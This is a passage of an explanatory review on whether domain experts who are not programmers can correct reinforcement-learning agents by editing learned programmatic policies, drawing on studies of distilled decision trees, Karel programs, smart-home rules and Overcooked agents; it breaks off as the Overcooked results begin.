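# Can Non-Expert Operators Correct AI Behavior by Editing Learned Programs?

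## What does correcting an agent by editing its program involve?

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, for example by setting the heating in an office or steering a car in a racing simulator. The rule it uses to choose an action in each situation is its *policy*. In most agents today, the policy is encoded in a neural network as numbers that are adjusted during training until the agent acts well, and nobody can tell what the agent will do next by looking at those numbers. Some researchers instead have the computer learn a *programmatic policy*, which is written as readable code such as if-then rules, a decision tree or a short program with loops. Supporters of programmatic policies often claim that the people who work with the system could correct it themselves. These people are *operators*, who run or supervise an AI system at work but did not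 build it. Many are *domain experts*, such as nurses, accountants or machinists, who know the task well but have no training in programming or machine learning.

Suppose a home heating controller has learned this program from a few months of records. The controller goes down the list of rules and follows the first one that applies.

1. If a window is open, turn the heating off.
2. If the motion sensor has registered no movement for three hours, heat to 15 °C.
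3. If the time is between 22:00 and 06:00, heat to 17 °C.
4. Otherwise, heat to 20 °C.

The family finds the bedrooms too cold at three in the morning. Sleeping people don't set off the motion sensor, so a few hours after bedtime the controller stops at rule 2 and never reaches rule 3. The repair changes one line: "If the motion sensor has registered no movement for three hours *and the time is between 06:00 and 22:00*, heat to 15 °C."

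Ruddick (2026), in *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems*, developed a method that learns real controllers of this kind, decision trees (branching if-then rules) that run home batteries and heat pumps. The learned trees did worse on real equipment than in simulation because the training data were not representative enough. Unrepresentative data can lead a learned program to include a rule like rule 2, which fits the records but fails in the house.

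A neural network has no explicit rules to edit, so someone has to retrain it with new data or a different reward and then test whether its behavior improved. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) describes a learned program for the video game Pong in which one of the six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the height of the ball. The two heights are 99.9% correlated in ordinary play, so the mistake does no harm there, but it matters in an altered game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Earlier researchers had dealt with the same problem by hiding the opponent and retraining the network. Kohler and colleagues instead replaced the opponent's height with the ball's height in the code, and the agent played as well as before in the ordinary game and also played well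 in the altered one. They were editing their own system, so the result shows that the repair is possible but not who else could make it.

### Languages, examples and demonstrations

Many programmatic policies use a *domain-specific language* (DSL), a small programming language whose words are the perceptions and actions of one kind of task. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses Karel, a simulated robot that moves about a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Karel's language has five perceptions, such as whether the way ahead is clear, and five actions, such as moving forward or turning left. Programs combine these with if-statements and loops. A small vocabulary makes programs easier to search for, but it also limits repair, because nobody can write a rule about something the language has no word for. Other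 policies use a general-purpose language. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists editable Python programs alongside those written in DSLs.

A domain expert may be able to read a program and still not know how to correct it. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018), an early statement of the approach, prints a learned program for the accelerator of a simulated racing car. The program is a single if-then-else statement and uses only two of the 29 available sensors. But both branches are formulas with the constants 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79, and they differ only in whether the target for engine speed is 0.44 or 0.40. A control engineer would recognize a standard design, but a racing driver, who is the domain expert here, might not know which number to change. Recent programs can look much the same. One rule in *Scheduling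 That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling work, gives priority to the largest remaining workload whenever a weighted sum of five features, with weights such as 1.20 and −1.84, is above zero.

Much of the relevant evidence comes from two neighboring fields, because few experiments have shown learned policies to people. In *programming by example* (PBE), the user gives inputs with the desired outputs, and the computer searches for a program that fits them. For instance, someone types "Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace", and the spreadsheet fills in the other surnames. In *programming by demonstration* (PbD), the user demonstrates a task, perhaps by moving a robot's arm, and the computer or robot builds a program from the recording. In both cases the user ends up responsible for a program they did not write, as the operator of a learned policy does.

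### Three groups of "non-experts"

Studies use "non-expert" for quite different people. In Trivedi and colleagues' study, it meant people who had programming experience but did not know the Karel language or its tasks. Work on robots often concerns domain experts who do not program. *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (Ajaykumar, Steele and Huang, 2021) gives healthcare and industrial workers as examples, and notes that such people may have a technical background but tend to have little or no programming experience. Other studies recruit members of the public. For *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) recruited thirty people online and asked them to repair if-then rules in a simulated smart home.

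The studies define "expert" differently. Zhang and colleagues count anyone with at least some programming experience as an expert, so someone they call an expert could be a non-expert in the Karel study.

Results for one group of operators may not apply to another. In the smart-home study, participants with programming experience did somewhat better overall, though the correlation was weak (0.275). But on a task about a garage door that sometimes stayed open, seven people gave up because they were set on using a loop, which the rule language does not have, and six of the seven had programming experience. A machinist would not bring the habit of using loops, and would also know what the machine ought to be doing, which a programmer or a member of the public probably would not.

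### Four steps of a correction

Zhang and colleagues divide debugging into four stages, which also apply to learned programs. For a correction to succeed, someone has to notice the unwanted behavior, find the part of the program responsible, make the right change, and check that the change had the intended effect and broke nothing else.

Noticing a fault depends mostly on watching the device and knowing how it should behave. The family with the cold bedrooms did not need to see any code. Trivedi and colleagues argue that a reader could also catch a fault before the program runs, which would be valuable where even one failure has serious consequences. But this is much harder for the reader than following up a complaint.

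Readable code makes a fault easier to find because a person can point to the rule that caused it. It also helps if the program has no randomness, because the fault then repeats. In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, An, Ding and Du (2024) ran a black-box heating controller ten times through the same simulated day. At a single moment, it could choose a heating target of either 15 °C or 22 °C, each with a probability above 10%. The decision tree they built to replace it always gives the same output for the same input.

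Still, the reader has to understand the program correctly. The smart-home rules had the form "IF something happens, WHILE a condition holds, THEN do this". Ten of the thirty participants worked without any debugging aid, on five tasks each. In 21 of those 50 sessions, they misunderstood what IF, WHILE or THEN meant, and they failed the task in all 21. In a typical case, a rule began "IF brightness goes below level 3". The rule fires only at the moment the brightness drops below 3, but several people thought it applied for as long as the room stayed dark, even though a tutorial had covered this point. Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025) also report, in *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, that non-programmers often get events wrong in such rules, despite the format's reputation for being easy.

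Readable code also makes the change itself easier, because the operator can type it in without a training run. But it doesn't give the operator knowledge of the equipment. In 14 of the 50 unaided sessions, people proposed sensors or devices that could not have solved the problem. Four of the ten participants did not realize that the simulated house had a brightness sensor outside, so they could not stop a blind from opening in the dark. Others left the faulty rule alone and added a second one to cancel it ("at 10pm, close the blind"), which doesn't stop the blind from opening again at 10:30.

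No more than two of the ten unaided participants fully solved any one of the four harder tasks. Five solved the easiest, which only required changing a switch-on time from 6:20pm to 4:00pm. These results are discouraging for such small programs, especially since the researchers had told participants what the problem was. But the participants were members of the public working with an unfamiliar simulated house, and the researchers had written the rules by hand, so we can't use these results to estimate how well a domain expert would correct a learned policy.

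It is easy to forget to check how an edit affects other situations. The edit to the heating program fixed the complaint, but if a family goes away for a week, the program will now heat the empty house to 17 °C every night instead of letting it fall to 15 °C. Nobody will be home to notice the waste. Reading the new line helps a little, but the operator mostly needs a way to try the program on other situations. Zhang and colleagues gave their other twenty participants software that proposed repairs and could show what each repair would have done to past events. Participants looked at that display in only 9 of 100 sessions.

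A computer can do part of the checking, and code makes this easier. An and colleagues test their heating trees against requirements. One is that when a room is colder than the comfort range, the target must be above the room's current temperature. Their software finds the branches that fail and corrects them. But somebody has to think of the requirements beforehand, and the one above would not catch the wasted heat in an empty house.

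### Measuring how well people judge programs

Experiments on reviewing usually score people in three ways. The *detection rate* is the share of real faults that a person notices. A *false alarm* is a judgment that a correct program is faulty. *Over-acceptance* means approving a program or output that is wrong. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 programs, 10 of which are faulty, and has a detection rate of 60%. The reviewer catches 6 faulty programs and over-accepts the other 4. If the reviewer also wrongly rejects 20% of the 90 sound programs, that adds 18 false alarms.

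| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Sound programs | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The reviewer detects 60% of the faulty programs, and the four in the "approved" column are cases of over-acceptance. Only 6 of the 24 rejected programs are faulty, because sound programs are so much more common that even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct rejections. If the reviewer goes on to edit everything rejected, 18 working programs are at risk of new faults.

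The number of correct judgments would not show any of this. The reviewer judges 78 of 100 programs correctly, while someone who approves every program without looking judges 90 correctly but catches none of the faulty ones. A detection rate therefore means little without the number of false alarms.

People can also mistake correct repairs for wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues found that in 10 of the 100 sessions where software proposed repairs, participants rejected every correct one offered. One woman rejected a repair that would have kept a blind shut because she wrongly believed that adding a condition makes a rule fire more often.

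### The optimistic and the sceptical view

Optimists hold that people can fix any fault they can read in a program, and that whoever knows the task is best placed to spot the fault. Trivedi and colleagues argue that learned programs let even non-experts with a basic grasp of programming diagnose and improve a policy.

Sceptics reply that designers intend these programs to be readable but haven't shown that people can read them. *Scheduling That Speaks* and *DiPRL* (2026) both present their policies as human-readable but leave studies with people to future work. Sceptics also doubt that following each line of a program is enough to tell whether the whole does the right thing, and they expect operators to approve programs that are wrong.

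## How does an agent's learned behavior become a program that people can edit?

Most of these agents learn by *reinforcement learning*. The agent tries actions, a formula chosen by the developers turns the results into a numerical *reward*, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. This suits neural networks because a tiny change to one of the network's numbers usually changes its behavior only slightly, so training can improve it in small steps. Programs don't change so smoothly, and swapping "left" for "right" in one line of a driving program sends the car off the track.

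Researchers therefore need another way to find a good program. Many first train a network and then fit a program to imitate it, which is called *distillation*. Others search directly for a program that earns a high reward. More recently, some have had a language model write and revise the program.

### Imitating a neural network

Distillation produced the racing program with the constants 3.97 and 48.79. Verma and colleagues started with a network that already drove well and a hand-written template called a *sketch*. Their sketch allowed standard engineering controllers and if-then-else statements to switch between them, but left the conditions and numbers blank. The computer recorded the network driving a lap, tried variations on its current program, tuned their numbers, and kept the program whose outputs came closest to the network's.

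The search needed both the sketch and the network. Without the sketch, it found no program in twelve hours that could complete a lap on either of two tracks. Without the network to imitate, it found a slow program for the easier track (2 minutes 7 seconds a lap, compared with 1 minute 2 seconds for the distilled program) and nothing for the harder one. The network itself took 54 seconds on the easier track. So people chose the form of the editable program before any learning took place, and that form made the program somewhat slower than the network.

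Recording only the network's own driving isn't enough, because a good driver never comes near the wall and so the recording has no examples of how to steer away from one. An imperfect copy drifts a little, gets into a situation that the recording doesn't cover, and drifts further. Verma and colleagues therefore let the program drive, recorded the situations it got into, and added the action that the network would have chosen in each. When they left this step out, no program finished a lap. The idea comes from an older algorithm, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), and *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes their method as imitation learning through DAgger.

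Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used the same idea to produce decision trees. Their algorithm, VIPER, has five steps:

1. Let the network play, and record each state (for instance, the positions and speeds of the ball and the paddle) together with the network's action.
2. Fit a decision tree to the records. A standard algorithm picks the test that best separates the recorded actions, such as "is the ball's height below 0.5?", splits the records in two, and does the same again within each part.
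3. Let the tree play, and record the states it gets into, each with the action the network would have chosen there.
4. Add these records to the old ones and fit a new tree.
5. After many rounds, keep the tree that plays best.

The Atari Pong experiment used 80 rounds, with ten recorded runs in each. Steps 3 and 4 still matter with current tools. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found that, on simple control problems and simulated robots, small policies trained only on the network's own records did worse than policies trained with DAgger.

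### Which mistakes matter

A small tree can't copy everything the network does, so it helps to decide which mistakes to avoid. VIPER gives every recorded state a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total reward to expect from state s onward if the network plays as usual. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect if the agent first takes action a and the network then plays as usual, and "min" selects the worst available action. The weight is therefore how much expected reward the agent would lose by taking the worst action in state s.

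VIPER randomly samples records to fit the tree, in proportion to their weights. A record's weight is the expected reward if the network plays on minus the expected reward after the worst move. When the ball in Pong is moving away from the agent's paddle, the agent can recover from any move, so these rewards might be 0.90 and 0.88, which gives a weight of 0.02. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, they might be 0.90 and −0.80, which gives a weight of 1.70. VIPER would draw the second record 85 times as often as the first.

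Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show that counting how often a policy agrees with the expert can be misleading. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor, with the largest prize behind a door just before the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy everywhere except at the door, so the agent walks past the door and wins nothing. Always going right disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere but wins nearly as much. A high rate of agreement with a network therefore doesn't show that a distilled program performs well.

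The evidence that weighting helps in practice is mixed. Bastani and colleagues' smallest tree with a perfect Pong score had 769 nodes (tests and final actions) with weighting and 7,967 without it. But when Kohler and colleagues developed INTERPRETER, the 2024 method that produced the Pong program described earlier, they found that weighted and unweighted trees of the same size played about equally well. They suggest that their networks' estimates of Q may have been too inaccurate for the weights to help, or that their trees gained more from a richer kind of test.

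### From a tree to Python

An ordinary decision tree compares one variable at a time with a fixed number. In Pong, however, the agent's next move depends on whether the ball is above or below the paddle. The tree has to approximate that comparison with many rules, such as "if the paddle is below 0.1 and the ball is above 0.1, go up" and "if the paddle is below 0.2 and the ball is above 0.2, go up". An *oblique* test does this in one line by comparing a difference with a number, as in "ball height minus paddle height is greater than 0".

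INTERPRETER gives the tree-building algorithm the difference between every pair of variables, as well as the variables themselves. On the Atari games, no tree limited to single variables came close to the network's score, even with many nodes. But the 172 variables in Seaquest make 14,706 pairs, and the algorithm ran out of memory on games of this size. INTERPRETER therefore drops any variable that never changes, such as the paddles' horizontal positions in Pong, before forming the pairs. This leaves 54 variables in Seaquest, or 1,431 pairs.

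The last step turns each test in the best tree into an if-else statement in Python and merges branches that lead to the same action. The whole process takes a few minutes. In words, the Pong program reads:

- If the player's height minus the ball's height is at most −0.59:
  - if the ball's horizontal position is at most −0.61, choose RIGHT;
  - if it isn't, choose LEFT when the height difference is at most −0.81, and otherwise do nothing.
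- If the height difference is larger and the ball's horizontal position is at most 0.05:
  - choose LEFT when the opponent's height is at most 0.25, and otherwise RIGHT.
- In all other cases:
  - choose RIGHT when the ball's horizontal position minus its height is above −0.20 and the height difference is above −0.43, and otherwise do nothing.

Anyone can read this in a minute, but to understand it they would need to know that the positions are on an adjusted scale and that RIGHT moves the paddle up and LEFT moves it down. They would also have to work out why it subtracts the ball's height from its horizontal position.

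Kohler and colleagues write that differences remain easy to understand because they can represent distances. The difference between the ball's position and the paddle's does. But the algorithm picks whichever difference fits the records, even if it doesn't represent a distance. For example, one test in the Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's horizontal position from a shark's vertical one.

Their farming example is even more relevant to domain experts. They distilled an agricultural expert's rule for fertilizing maize, which applies amounts of 27, 35 and 54 at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The program reproduced the expert's decisions exactly, and an agricultural specialist confirmed that it relied on sensible variables. But it uses tests like "nitrogen minus days since planting is below −17.5", and the numbers 45 and 80 appear nowhere in it. An agronomist who wanted to move the second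 application from day 45 to day 50 would have no date to change in the program, although the same edit would be easy in the original rule.

### Searching for a program from reward alone

A decision tree chooses one action at a time and has no loops, so it can't express "keep moving until you reach a wall" as a programmer would. Trivedi and colleagues wanted to find programs with loops without imitating a trained network. Searching program text directly is hard because a small edit can change a program's behavior a lot, so their 2021 algorithm, LEAPS, first learns a map that places programs with similar behavior near each other.

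To make the map, a computer generated 50,000 random programs in the language of the Karel robot, not written for any particular task. One neural network, the *encoder*, learned to turn each program into a list of numbers, which serves as its position on the map. Another, the *decoder*, learned to turn the position back into a program. Training pushed the decoded program to match the original in both text and behavior, because programs with different text, such as "repeat twice: move" and "move, move", can do the same thing. A third network learned to predict a program's actions from its position. As a result, programs that behave alike tend to be close together on the map.

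When someone sets a task, LEAPS searches the map with the *cross-entropy method*:

1. Pick a batch of positions at random from some region of the map.
2. Decode each position into a program.
3. Run the programs on the task and add up the reward that each one earns.
4. Shift the region toward the positions with the best programs, and start again.

The search ends when it settles on one area of the map or reaches a set number of rounds. It uses the same map for every Karel task. Programs near each other on the map behave alike, so a small step usually changes behavior only slightly, unlike in a search through raw program text. The best candidate is an ordinary Karel program, and Trivedi and colleagues later had people edit some of these programs.

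Newer work can also do without the map. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) covers factory scheduling, where the policy decides which job a machine should take next. The algorithm replaces a randomly chosen part of the current program with a new random part, tunes the weights, and keeps the best of several such variants. On the largest benchmark problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, the program's schedules took 1.02% longer than the best known ones, compared with 7.06% for a neural network choosing among the same actions and 8.31% for the best single rule. Training took 22 minutes on average, compared with 70 for the network. So a program doesn't always perform worse than a network, at least when people have supplied a good vocabulary for the task.

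In this case the actions are five rules of thumb that factories already use, such as "take the job whose next operation is shortest". A production planner would recognize all five and could swap one for another. Changing when the program uses each rule would be much harder, because that depends on weighted sums that the planner would have more trouble understanding.

### Programs written by a language model

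A language model can write conditions in ordinary words from the start. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to write policies for Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. The model writes one set of rules to predict what the partner will do and another to choose the agent's own action, then translates both into Python. The program plays with a partner while a log records each scene and whether the chosen action worked. The model reads the log, finds a branch that did harm, and proposes a change to that branch alone. A new version replaces the old one only if it scores at least as well. After ten rounds, the program runs without the language model.

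In one kitchen, the first version sent the agent to fetch a dish whenever soup was ready, even when a pot still needed onions. The model changed the rule so that the agent fetches a dish only when no pot needs onions. With this and two other local repairs, the average score rose from 160.0 to 186.7.

Someone who has worked in a kitchen could follow these rules far more easily than the Pong program, because the conditions are about empty hands, onions and dishes. But the first version has several overlapping rules for an agent with empty hands, so the reader has to work out which one takes effect. The language model found the faulty branch, using a detailed log and a score. Twenty volunteers played alongside the finished agents, but none edited the rules.

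### The developers' own edits

Kohler and colleagues showed that a small edit to a distilled program can greatly change its behavior. According to the manual for the game Seaquest, the player's submarine is supposed to pick up divers and bring them to the surface, but the agent is rewarded for killing enemies and gets no reward for each diver it rescues. The network therefore learned to fight, and the distilled program copied that behavior. Kohler and colleagues added a two-line Python rule at the top of the program that makes the submarine go up if `diver_0.x` is above zero. The share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

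This is a large effect for two lines, but it is weaker evidence for readable programs than it seems. The new rule comes before everything else, so whoever writes it needs to know what `diver_0.x` stands for but doesn't need to understand the rest of the program. The same two lines could be placed before a neural network, which would then run only when there is no diver. A rule at the top also overrides whatever the program would have done about a nearby shark.

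The Pong edit is a better test because it changed a condition inside the learned program. But someone first had to know that the condition was wrong, and watching ordinary games would hardly have revealed it, because the opponent's paddle stays at nearly the same height as the ball.

Kohler and colleagues already knew about both faults. They credit the discovery to *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), an earlier study that Delfosse also worked on. Its researchers first looked at importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect a network's choice. The maps marked the player, the ball and the opponent as relevant, which looks sensible. But decision rules extracted from the agent showed that it relied on the opponent's paddle. The researchers then discovered that the game moves this paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay.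 When they built the altered game with the motionless opponent, the agents' scores fell sharply.

Readable rules helped uncover the Pong fault, which supports the optimists. But the readers were specialists working on a research project, and they confirmed their suspicion by building an altered version of the game. When Kohler and colleagues made their edit, they already knew which variable to look for and had a test ready. Their result therefore covers only the last two steps of a correction, making the change and checking it.

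Distillation can also introduce new faults. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network that played a simplified Pong into a tree with only 31 nodes. The tree scored perfectly in their test games, so an operator watching those games would have seen nothing wrong. Using a mathematical checker, they then found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The original network didn't fail in that situation. The researchers traced the failure to a clearly bad action in one range of states, added a test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there, and used the checker to prove that the new tree never loses.

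### What an edit can't reach

All of these programs depend on something else to supply their input variables. For INTERPRETER's Atari programs, separate software reads the positions of the balls, sharks and divers from the game's memory and passes them on as numbers, so the programs never process an image. Verma and colleagues also used sensor readings and left camera images to future work. In a warehouse or a hospital, the numbers might come from a neural network that interprets camera images. If that network labels a person as a shelf, the rule "stop if a person is near" will fail even though it is correct, and nothing in the program's text would show the operator why.

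Poor perception can also explain a strange rule. In Pong, the picture of the ball flickers, and the 2024 study suggests that the agent came to rely on the opponent's paddle for this reason, since the paddle may be a steadier signal. Editing the rule to use the ball instead of the opponent worked well in Kohler and colleagues' tests. On a device with a less reliable ball detector, the same sensible-looking edit could make the agent perform worse, and the operator would need to know about the detector to foresee this.

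The list of variables also limits what the program can do, as the vocabulary does in Karel. If the list leaves out the submarine's oxygen level in Seaquest, neither training nor an edit can make the agent surface when its air runs low. Kohler and colleagues give a similar example from Ms. Pac-Man, where object detectors may treat the walls as background even though a player has to know where they are to get through the maze. In either case, a programmer has to extend the software that supplies the variables.

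Leaving a variable out can also prevent faults. Bastani and colleagues gave their Pong tree variables for the ball and the player's own paddle but none for the opponent, so it couldn't have learned the shortcut that later needed repair. Whoever chooses the vocabulary has a good deal of influence over which faults and repairs are possible, usually long before an operator sees the program.

The available actions also limit what an operator can correct. The Overcooked rules choose among actions such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, while a separate, handwritten component plans the agent's movements. The rules have no variable for where the two cooks are standing. If the agent keeps blocking its partner in a narrow passage, the operator has no rule to correct and no way to tell the agent to step aside.

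Finally, some tasks are too hard for the small trees that people can read. With 64 nodes, INTERPRETER's programs matched or beat the network on six of eight Atari games. But none matched it on Tennis, nor on Walker2d and Hopper, in which a simulated robot must walk on two legs or hop on one. Kohler and colleagues partly solved the problem for Tennis by distilling two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, and writing a line of code that switches between them. The combination outperformed the single programs with 32 and 64 nodes. However, this required knowing how the network's strategy divides and running two new rounds of distillation, which few operators could do from a text editor.

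### Size against readability

More complicated tasks tend to need bigger programs. Bastani and colleagues' trees from 2018 show how quickly the size can grow:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Running robot (half-cheetah) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

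Later methods have brought some of these numbers down. INTERPRETER needed as few as 16 nodes to outperform its network on Pong, although the program it printed scores 15.5 rather than a perfect 21. But smaller trees can't remove the conflict altogether, as a calculation in *Scheduling That Speaks* makes clear. Suppose that every test in a program shrinks the range of situations still under consideration to at most a fraction c of its former size. Then the best program of depth d (the number of tests on the way to an action) falls short of the best possible policy by no more than

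K × cᵈ

where K is a constant that depends on the task. Take c to be one half. Going from depth 4 to depth 8 makes the maximum shortfall sixteen times smaller, but it also raises the number of possible endings from 16 to 256. The assumption about c is generous, since a single test usually narrows down a situation in only one respect, so real programs may need more depth than the formula suggests. *Scheduling That Speaks* limits its programs to depth 4, on the grounds that people find large programs hard to understand.

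How hard a program is to read depends on what the reader is trying to do. *Simulatability* is how well a person can predict what a model will do by working through it, and the computer scientist Zachary Lipton has pointed out that this can mean either working out a single action or reading the whole model. The Pong tree with 769 nodes has 385 endings, but a reader can trace any one decision through at most 16 tests, which is tedious but possible. That would be enough for an operator who wants to know why the paddle just moved up. An operator who changes a test near the top needs to understand much more of the tree, because the change affects every branch below it.

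Kohler and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both kinds of difficulty without asking people. They rewrote each policy as plain Python with every calculation spelled out, so that a short command couldn't hide a long computation. They used the time the computer took to choose an action as a stand-in for the effort of working out one decision, and the program's size in bytes as a stand-in for the effort of reading it all. They measured roughly 40,000 policies this way, including trees, oblique trees, linear formulas and small neural networks.

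No type of policy gave the best balance of readability and performance on every task. A small neural network was best by both measures on a simulated moon landing, and a tree was best on Pong. On Seaquest, which has 180 variables, no policy reached the score the researchers had set for solving it. Trees did well on running time because each decision follows only one path, but they could be larger than networks because the unused paths still take up space. Anyone planning to give programs to operators would therefore have to compare the options for each task.

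These measures are easy to compute, and their ranking of trees above networks on computing time fits earlier studies with people. But they don't measure whether a program uses quantities a domain expert recognizes, which the expert would care about most. For example, a computer takes no longer to evaluate "nitrogen minus days since planting" than the height of a ball above a paddle. Replacing every meaningful variable name with a single letter would even improve a program's score, because the program would take up fewer bytes.

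For the 2024 study, Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate four kinds of policy for Pong from 0 to 10, including on how easily they could correct each one. INTERPRETER's program received the highest ratings for explainability, interpretability and trust. These ratings don't help much in judging whether non-experts could correct the program, because the participants were experts in the technology and didn't have to find a fault or change any code. The instructions also included the sentence "You do not have to carefully read them".

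## Have people other than the developers improved learned policies by editing them?

At least two experiments have let people other than the developers edit a learned policy and then measured its performance. One used the Karel robot and the other the cooking game Overcooked. Participants improved the agent in both, although editing helped in only one of the two Overcooked kitchens. The conditions were favorable, because the Karel participants were programmers who saw a new score after every edit, and the Overcooked participants were mostly engineering students.

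### Three programmers and the Karel robot

Trivedi and colleagues ran the Karel experiment in 2021 as a small part of their work on LEAPS, a method that searches a learned map of programs. They chose three tasks that LEAPS hadn't fully solved. In TopOff, the robot has to add a marker wherever the bottom row already has one. In FourCorner, it has to put a marker in each corner of the grid, and in Harvester, it has to collect a marker from every square. LEAPS had produced five programs for each task, and participants received the one with the middle score.

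The three participants had programming experience, but none knew the Karel language or the tasks. Each had 30 minutes per program, which included learning the language, working out what the program did and testing changes. They could ask for clarification, but the researchers wouldn't answer questions about how to improve the program.

The screen showed the robot carrying out the current program, next to a box where participants could edit the program's text. It also showed the scores of the current and original versions and the participant's best score so far. Another box reported syntax errors and warned participants who had changed too much. Adding, deleting or replacing one action, loop or if-statement counted as one edit. Participants could first make up to five edits, and then tried the same program again with a limit of three.

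| Version | TopOff | FourCorner | Harvester | Mean of the three scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned program | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Score with up to 3 edits | 0.95 ± 0.07 | 0.75 ± 0.35 | 0.85 ± 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Gain with up to 3 edits | 10.5% | 200% | 80.9% | 61% |
| Score with up to 5 edits | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.92 ± 0.12 | 0.89 ± 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Gain with up to 5 edits | 16.3% | 268% | 89.4% | 78% |

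The highest possible score is 1, and the figures after ± are standard deviations across the three people. Trivedi and colleagues report average improvements of 97.1% with three edits and 125% with five. They averaged the percentage improvements for the three tasks, which gives FourCorner a lot of influence because its program started at only 0.25. A perfect score on TopOff, by contrast, counts as an improvement of just 16.3%. Averaging the scores first, as in the last column, gives gains of about 61% and 78%, which are still large.

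The averages hide some differences between people. On FourCorner, a mean of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.35 would fit two perfect scores and one score of 0.25, where the program started. If so, one of the three people gained nothing from three edits, despite having just worked on the same program with five. Everyone worked with five edits first, so the three-edit scores come from people who had already practiced.

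One repair shows that a participant might need to understand only a little of the learned code. The FourCorner program made the robot turn right more than two dozen times in a row, put down a marker and turn twice more. One participant left almost all of the turns alone and added a loop near the end that made the robot walk nine squares, put down a marker and turn right, four times. This took three edits and earned a perfect score.

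The repair was sensible, since turning on the spot does no harm. But to write the loop, the participant only needed to know the robot's position and direction after it stopped turning, and the animation showed both. The loop is nearly a complete new program attached to the old one, so it is better evidence that programmers can write short Karel programs than that they can correct learned ones.

### How a visible score helps

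The score on the screen made two of the four steps in a correction easy: noticing the fault and checking the repair. Participants could see from the start roughly how poor the program was, and after each change they could see at once whether it had helped. Someone who didn't understand the program could still try an edit and undo it if the score fell.

A computer can do that too, as the scheduling algorithm described earlier does when it replaces random parts of a program and keeps the best variant. Trivedi and colleagues had no comparison group, such as people editing without a score or software trying random edits under the same limit, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from reading the code.

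Participants in the smart-home study described earlier had no score, and most of the unaided ones didn't fully solve the harder tasks, even though the researchers had told them what was wrong. The comparison is limited because the two studies also differ in other ways, including how much programming the participants had done.

Scoring a policy also requires a written definition of good behavior. In a simulator, the reward formula provides one. A family with cold bedrooms can complain about them, but has no score that goes up when someone fixes the right rule.

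Where a reward exists, it is usually the one used to train the agent, so it can't be relied on to reveal a fault that it caused. For example, the two-line rule that made the Seaquest agent rescue divers would have raised the game score little, if at all. The score might even have fallen, because a surfacing submarine has less time to fight, and an operator who relied on the score could have deleted the rule.

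### Fifty people and a cooking partner

*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment, with 50 participants and several comparison groups. The researchers wanted to let people change how an AI partner behaves in Overcooked.

They illustrate the problem with an agent that other researchers had published. A person playing with it put an ingredient on the central counter for the agent to pick up. The agent stood still for about 80% of the remaining game, and the team scored zero. The team scored 40 only when the person adopted the agent's habits, with each cook fetching ingredients separately and both walking clockwise around the kitchen. The agent's policy was a neural network, so the person had no direct way to tell it to use the counter.

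Paleja and colleagues trained agents whose policies were decision trees. The inputs were 13 yes-or-no facts about what each cook was holding, the state of the pots and the items on the counters. Each action was a whole chore, such as "get an onion". Training began with trees of 256 leaves (final outcomes), and software then removed redundant or unreachable branches. The final tree had two leaves for one kitchen and three for the other. A tree with two leaves is a single if-else statement, so these policies were far smaller than the Pong program.

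However, each leaf could list several actions with a probability for each, so the agent might act differently if the same situation recurred.

The researchers randomly assigned ten people to each of five groups:

| Group | Partner | Between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Decision tree | The person could change the tree |
| Self-training | Decision tree | The agent trained for five minutes using recent play, and the person saw the resulting tree |
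| Visible tree | Fixed decision tree | The person saw the tree |
| Hidden tree | The same fixed decision tree | The person had a pause but didn't see the tree |
| Network | Fixed neural network, trained with a varied set of partners | The person had a pause |

Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens, aiming to score as high as possible in the last round. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, a barrier separates the cooks, so they have to pass things to each other. In Optional Collaboration, each cook can work alone, but a soup that mixes onions and tomatoes is worth 50 points, while a soup with one ingredient is worth only 30. Mixed soups are easier to make when the cooks pass ingredients across the counter.

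People in the editing group used a graphical editor instead of typing code. They could add or remove tests, choose which fact a test checked, and change the actions or their probabilities. They had no time limit. The editor limited trees to a depth of four, which allows up to 16 leaves.

### Where editing helped

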